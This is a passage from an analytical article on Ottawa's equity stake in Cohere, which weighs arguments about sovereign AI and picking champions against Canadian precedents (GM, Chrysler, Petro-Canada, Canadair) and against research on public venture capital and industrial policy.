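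Chip executives want other kinds of help as well. Paul Slaby, who runs Canada's Semiconductor Council, and Niraj Mathur, who runs the chip start-up Blumind, told Scott that independence would take more Canadian late-stage capital, prominent customers and tax incentives. Hamid Arabzadeh, chief executive of the chip company Ranovus, went further and asked for "affirmative action" of the kind China used to create Huawei. Slaby's list is probably the better guide, since a purchase order from a federal data centre could have helped Tenstorrent more than a federal stake in the company.

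Canada doesn't lose everything when a foreign company buys a Canadian one. AMD bought the Toronto-area chipmaker ATI in 2006 and still has a major office there. Bajic spent much of his career at AMD before he started his own companies, and AMD has since invested in Cohere. But ATI was competing with Nvidia when AMD bought it, and Canada might now have a chip giant of its own if ATI had stayed independent. Nobody can know whether it would have prospered.

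Harvey Naglie, a former adviser to Ontario's finance ministry, argues in a memo for the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Toronto research group, that public growth capital should come with conditions, such as expanding in Canada. But he warns that restricting companies too tightly would discourage the sales that free people and money for new ventures. Investors who expect Ottawa to block a profitable sale will pay less for shares.

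Laurent Carbonneau of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a lobby group for technology companies, doubts that government stakes give companies any reason to grow in Canada. He told BetaKit in June that such stakes could create "strange and counterproductive incentives". He may have meant that founders would court ministers instead of customers, or that companies would avoid a state shareholder because it might put off a later buyer. He would prefer Ottawa to make Canada a good place to expand a company in any industry.

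Budget 2026 did some of what he wants. Besides the mega-deduction, it included a tax incentive modelled on the American exemption for small business shares, according to Riehl. The incentive lets investors choose the companies, and could have helped Taalas's early backers as much as Cohere's. It could also make founders more willing to sell to foreign buyers, since they would keep more of the proceeds.

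### Dependence on foreign AI

The argument from strategic dependence became more persuasive in 2026. Washington told Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two most powerful models, shortly after the Canadian government gained access. It later allowed Anthropic to lift the restrictions. Solomon told BetaKit that this had been a clarifying moment for some people. He argues that Canada will rely on AI for important work, that a foreign government can cut off the supply, and that the country therefore needs its own supplier.

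The first two premises look sound, but the conclusion also requires that the domestic supplier can do the same work. Cohere could keep a ministry's document searches running if American models disappeared. It is much less likely to replace the most powerful models, which are the ones Washington restricted, because its competitors spend so much more on developing them. Solomon also said that only Canada, the United States, China and France have a large language model, but companies in other countries, including South Korea and Saudi Arabia, develop them too.

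Some experts think Canada can deal with its dependence on American technology more cheaply. *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) covers an August webinar where speakers pointed out that France and Germany use American data centres and AI models under local laws that protect sensitive data. The speakers also doubted that Ottawa's $2.3 billion strategy was enough to change much. Laws like these are a good answer to worries about who can read Canadian records, but no Canadian law can force an American company to keep supplying a model that Washington has told it to withdraw.

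Others think Ottawa should own more. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) asks whether Canadians will get the value from the government's $2 billion computing programme or whether the money will pass through to large American companies. Conservative MP Michael Cooper made a related complaint to Solomon, calling the first $240 million for Cohere a handout to the American company CoreWeave, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. A publicly owned model would give the state control that a 4.5% stake can't, but taxpayers would have to pay for each new generation.

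### A public share of the profits

The argument for sharing the profits is easier to explain to voters. If public money makes a company more valuable, the public should get some of the gain. Ali Asaria, co-founder of the AI company Transformer Lab, supports equity for this reason (McIntyre, 2026, *Tech leaders welcome new AI funding but warn against government overreach*). He said that without a share for Canadians, people may see the spending as a way to make founders and investors billionaires.

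He is right that shares are better than grants in this respect. But his argument compares two ways of funding a company, so it only helps once Ottawa has decided to fund the company. The public also collects part of any company's success through taxes, without the risk of buying shares.

The sums are also modest. If Cohere's share price doubled after Ottawa paid in full, Canada would gain $1.6 billion before borrowing costs, or about $39 for each of roughly 41 million Canadians. If Cohere failed, each would lose the same amount. Chambers has attacked the Canada Strong Fund on similar grounds. In a Conservative Party of Canada statement, he quotes a Montreal Economic Institute report that calls the fund "a state lending bank wearing the branding of a wealth fund". The description fits the Cohere purchase less well because Ottawa is buying shares, but there too the government is investing while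 running a deficit.

### Whether ministers should choose

Many critics in the technology industry object to the government choosing the companies. Shelby Austin, who runs Arteria AI, a Toronto company that sells software to large banks, said naming champions is wonderful for the chosen few. BetaKit's *Arteria AI CEO Shelby Austin is wary of Canada naming national tech champions* quotes her as wanting to "widen our aperture" and let the market decide. Newton thinks venture capitalists should pick winners while governments improve tax and immigration policy to attract founders.

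Boris Wertz, a venture capitalist at Version One Ventures, told McIntyre that large AI funding rounds can come together in weeks, so a government that takes months will attract the companies nobody else wanted. This problem, which economists call adverse selection, is a serious risk for the Canadian Tech Growth Fund, but it doesn't describe Cohere, which had plenty of private investors.

Supporters of champions think the greater danger is spreading money too thinly. James Neufeld, founder of the news-monitoring company Samdesk, and Patrick Pichette, then at Inovia, both argued for concentrating government support on fewer companies. Raquel Urtasun, who runs the self-driving vehicle company Waabi, welcomed the AI strategy as "a much needed plan" for companies that want to grow in Canada. Their case has some merit for businesses with high fixed costs. Splitting $1.6 billion among a hundred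 developers would give each $16 million, which is too little to train a competitive large model.

Almost everyone in this debate recommends a policy that would suit them. Pichette's firm owned Cohere shares, venture capitalists earn fees when the government sends money through their funds, and a founder who hasn't been named a champion has reason to dislike the idea. Their arguments still deserve an answer, but we can learn little from the number of people on each side.

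Solomon rejected the suggestion that champions might become monopolies. In BetaKit's *Canada’s AI minister says he’s more worried about creating unicorns than monopolies* (2026), he says he worries about "how can I create 20 more Coheres". (A unicorn is a private start-up worth more than US$1 billion.) Buying into 20 more on the same terms would cost $32 billion, more than the Canada Strong Fund's initial funding. He also admitted that "there's no guarantee in business", and mentioned Nortel and BlackBerry, two Canadian technology companies that led their markets before Nortel collapsed and BlackBerry shrank.

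Jim Balsillie, former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, objects on different grounds. He argues that the deal undermines the imperative for strategic government investment, according to Riehl, who cites a *National Post* column by John Ivison. Balsillie evidently thinks such investment is necessary, so his criticism should worry ministers more than general opposition to state ownership. If voters come to see the Cohere deal as an expensive favour to one company, a later government may find it hard to fund something Canada needs more.

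Ben Bergen of the venture capital association favoured a growth fund that would invest on market terms, take minority positions and draw in private investors. Those conditions are also a fair test of the Cohere deal. The deal meets the condition on minority positions, and private investors would supply about 77% of the round if it is filled, though some might have invested without Ottawa. Nobody outside the deal can check whether its terms match the market's. Bergen also hoped that support would outlast the government, which is far from certain because Conservatives are already challenging the deal.

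### General Motors and Chrysler

The largest modern precedent for Champagne's claim that Canada had "done it before" is the 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler. Canada and Ontario lent the two carmakers $13.7 billion, two-thirds of it from Ottawa, alongside a much larger American rescue.

The Government of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2015) reports that Canada and Ontario provided GM with $10.8 billion and exchanged $9.8 billion of their loans for 11.7% of its ordinary shares and US$403 million of preferred shares. Canada sold 35 million ordinary shares at US$33 each when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010, and another 30 million at US$36.65 in 2013. It then transferred 36.7 million to Ontario and sold its last 73.4 million in April 2015. Torys' *Canada divests its remaining shares in General Motors* (2015) puts the price of that final sale at about US$2.6 billion, or roughly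 US$35.40 a share.

The seller was a subsidiary of CDEV, the Crown corporation that negotiated the Cohere purchase 11 years later. In that sense Champagne was right that Canada had done it before.

The finance minister told Parliament in 2015 that the federal government had recovered $6.4 billion of the $7.2 billion it put into GM, according to openparliament.ca. That is a loss of $800 million, or 11%, before the cost of borrowing the money for up to six years. He said the rescue had saved 52,000 jobs. If that figure is right and all those jobs would have been lost without the rescue, each cost about $15,000 to save. The same loss on Cohere would come to $800,000 for each of the 1,000 jobs the company has promised.

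Chrysler worked out worse. The new company that emerged from bankruptcy repaid a $1.7 billion loan in 2011, and according to Radio Canada International (2018), the media wrongly took this to mean Chrysler had settled all its debts. In March 2018, the government wrote off another loan, of US$1.125 billion, that had gone to the old company. With nine years of interest, the write-off came to $2,595,974,536, according to Maclean's.

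The public accounts recorded the loss in one line that didn't name the borrower, and CBC News worked out that it was Chrysler. Jim Carr, the trade minister at the time, said the officials who made the loan "knew it would be 100 per cent written off", according to Darpan Magazine. If he was right, the loan was in effect a grant, and Ottawa disclosed its full cost nine years late. The same could happen with Cohere if the government overpaid for its shares and then didn't disclose their value.

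The *2014 Fall Report of the Auditor General of Canada* also found gaps in the preparation. The industry department gathered useful information on whether the carmakers could recover, but it never required final restructuring plans for their Canadian operations. It also had little analysis to justify the amount it gave GM's Canadian pension plans, which received more than a third of the federal money for GM. Officials replied that they had left the details to the companies, the union and Ontario and were working in a crisis, whereas Ottawa faced no such emergency with Cohere.

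The carmakers promised to keep a proportionate share of their North American production in Canada for a limited period. In November 2018, three and a half years after Ottawa sold its last shares, GM announced that it would stop assembling vehicles in Oshawa, Ontario. It reopened the plant in 2021. A promise with an end date may only postpone a decision to leave, and Cohere's promises on jobs and computing both run to 2030.

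A rescue is also a different kind of investment from the one in Cohere. In 2009 private lenders had retreated, and without government help GM and Chrysler would probably have stopped production in Canada, damaging the parts makers that supplied their competitors. Cohere was growing and had other investors. The public benefit of saving GM was therefore easier to identify, and it could have justified even a loss on the shares.

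### Petro-Canada and Canadair

Two older examples are closer to Cohere, because Ottawa was trying to build companies for the long term. Parliament created Petro-Canada, a state oil company, in 1975, after the first oil shock, when foreign companies controlled most of the Canadian industry. The reasoning, much like Solomon's, was that Canada depended on something vital that foreigners controlled, so the state needed its own company.

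Petro-Canada grew by buying the Canadian businesses of foreign oil companies with several billion dollars of public money. The government began selling shares in 1991 and sold its last 19% in 2004 for about $3.2 billion. The company survived and became a large Canadian employer, which counts in the policy's favour. But the final sale alone doesn't show that taxpayers made a profit, because they had waited nearly 30 years and the oil price was rising when Ottawa sold, so ordinary oil shares might have done as well.

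Ottawa bought the aircraft makers de Havilland Canada in 1974 and Canadair in 1976 to save the domestic industry after the companies' foreign owners lost interest. Canadair then spent heavily on a new business jet, the Challenger. In 1982 it reported a loss of about $1.4 billion, at the time the largest in Canadian corporate history. In 1986 the government sold Canadair to Bombardier for about $120 million and de Havilland to Boeing.

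Canadair is an uncomfortable precedent for a company that has to pay for research before it can sell a product. But Bombardier developed a successful regional jet from the Challenger's design, so Canada kept an aircraft industry it might otherwise have lost. Most of the profit went to Bombardier's shareholders, although the public had paid for the development.

Canadair also had no private shareholders to object as its costs rose. Cohere has many, and because they have far more money at risk than Ottawa, they have good reason to stop wasteful spending. They can also refuse to fund the next round, which would warn ministers of trouble. Canadair's managers never had to give ministers such a warning.

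| Precedent | Public money | Recovered | Difference from Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 2009–2015 | $7.2 billion, federal | $6.4 billion | Rescue in a crisis |
| Chrysler, 2009–2018 | $2.9 billion, federal and Ontario | Mainly a $1.7 billion loan repayment | Rescue, mostly through loans |
| Petro-Canada, 1975–2004 | Several billion dollars | About $3.2 billion from the last sale alone | Founded by the state |
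| Canadair, 1976–1986 | Loss of about $1.4 billion in 1982 alone | About $120 million from the sale | Fully state-owned |

Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, and none involved Ottawa taking a small stake in a growing technology company alongside private investors. BDC has made many such investments, on a smaller scale.

### Research on public venture capital

Economists have studied thousands of such smaller investments. In *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann compared companies around the world that had venture capital from private funds, government-backed funds or both. Companies with both raised more in total than those with only private backing, and much more than those with only government backing. Markets with more government-backed investment also had more venture capital per company, which suggests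 that public money mostly added to private money instead of replacing it.

Companies with mixed funding were also more likely to go public or be sold, largely because they had raised more money. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2010, the three economists found that companies with a moderate share of government funding did better than those with only private funding, while those with a large share did worse.

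Cohere's government funding seems to be within that limit. Ottawa would supply 23% of a full Series E, and about 17% of everything Cohere would then have raised. But in the 2010 version, the better results appeared only for funds that governments supported without owning outright, and CDEV is wholly state-owned. The weak results for heavy government funding came mostly from periods when private money was plentiful, as it was for AI companies before the November sell-off.

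In these studies, a company usually counts as a success if someone buys it. By that measure Taalas is a success, but Solomon sees it as the kind of loss the policy should prevent. The research can show whether public money helps companies become valuable, but it offers much less evidence on whether that money keeps them in Canada.

Earlier Canadian evidence is less favourable. *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006), by Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh, used data from 1977 to 2001 to examine labour-sponsored funds, which needed a union as sponsor. Canadian governments subsidised these funds through tax credits for small savers. A saver who invested $5,000 could typically get $1,500 back in federal and provincial credits. Her investment then cost her $3,500, so she could accept a poor return that a pension fund would refuse.

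The subsidised funds could therefore pay more for shares in promising companies. Higher prices lowered other investors' expected profits, so they put less into their own funds. Cumming and MacIntosh concluded that this effect was strong enough to shrink Canada's total supply of venture capital. Their warning about subsidised money with weak managers would apply to Cohere if Ottawa accepted a price or terms that private investors would not, which is another reason the undisclosed terms matter.

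Brander and Hellmann, with Edward Egan, also found that Canadian companies backed by government-sponsored funds did worse than privately backed ones. The government-backed companies had fewer and smaller stock market listings and acquisitions, and fewer patents. The funds may have chosen weaker companies, as Wertz fears, or given good ones less useful advice. The researchers found some signs of less useful advice and of crowding out private investment, but could not determine the cause. Cohere already had experienced private investors to advise it, so it depends less on the skills of its public shareholder.

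A tax credit that lets investors choose the companies seems to have worked better in British Columbia. NACO (2026), a lobby group for individual start-up investors, cites research by Hellmann and Paul Schure on the province's programme between 2001 and 2008. They found that $256 million of tax credits accompanied more than $2.3 billion of private investment, and that governments collected $2.92 in tax for every dollar of credit.

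Both ratios call for caution. At British Columbia's 30% rate, $256 million of credits would correspond to about $850 million of eligible investment, so most of the $2.3 billion came from investment that did not receive the credit. Some of the companies would also have raised money and paid tax without the programme. NACO wants a national credit, so it has an interest in citing the best result. The programme is still useful evidence for Austin and Newton, because officials did not have to choose the winners.

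### Research on industrial policy

Economists used to be more sceptical of governments that favour particular industries. In *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2024), a review of the evidence, Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik argue that many older studies merely recorded that subsidised industries did badly. Governments often subsidise industries that are already in trouble, so poor results can't by themselves show that the subsidies did harm.

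Newer studies use situations that resemble an experiment. Juhász studied Napoleon's blockade of British trade, which protected some French regions from British cotton yarn much better than others, and found that the better-protected regions adopted mechanical spinning faster. In *Manufacturing Revolutions* (2025), Lane compared the heavy industries that South Korea promoted from 1973 with those it did not. The promoted industries grew more and kept their advantage after the policy ended in 1979. Companies that bought their products also benefited.

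The review's overall verdict on recent work is more positive than the older consensus, with the caveat that results depend on the circumstances and on how well a government carries out its policy. This is some support for Champagne's view that the state can help create an industry, but weaker support for choosing Cohere, because South Korea promoted whole industries, many of them with several companies, and pressed companies to prove themselves by exporting. If one failed, another could hire its engineers and take over its customers.

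The closest Canadian equivalent would be to help every developer that meets a published standard, for example through cheaper computing or federal contracts open to all of them. Naglie's memo suggests asking of any such measure, "Does this instrument build something Canada will still have when the funding ends?" By that test, a data centre and a thousand experienced engineers would count for more than a rise in Cohere's valuation, and would still count if the company later failed, provided the engineers stayed.

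### One large stake instead of many small ones

Even favourable research on venture capital describes the average result of many investments, but Ottawa is making a single, very large one. Suppose each company in a group has a one in five chance of returning ten times the money invested and otherwise returns nothing. An investor doubles its money on average, but if it backs only one company, it has a four in five chance of losing everything.

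With $1.6 billion, a government could put $25 million into each of 64 such companies. If each succeeded or failed independently, the government would have about a 2% chance of losing money overall. If it put the full $1.6 billion into one company, the average return would be the same, but it would have an 80% chance of losing everything.

Cohere is much safer than the companies in this example because it has revenue, large customers and other investors, but for the same reason it is unlikely to return ten times what Ottawa pays. The example also understates the risk of investing in the 64 companies, since a fall in the AI market would hurt most of them at once. Still, a government with one very large stake will find it harder to abandon a company that is doing badly, particularly after ministers have called it a champion.
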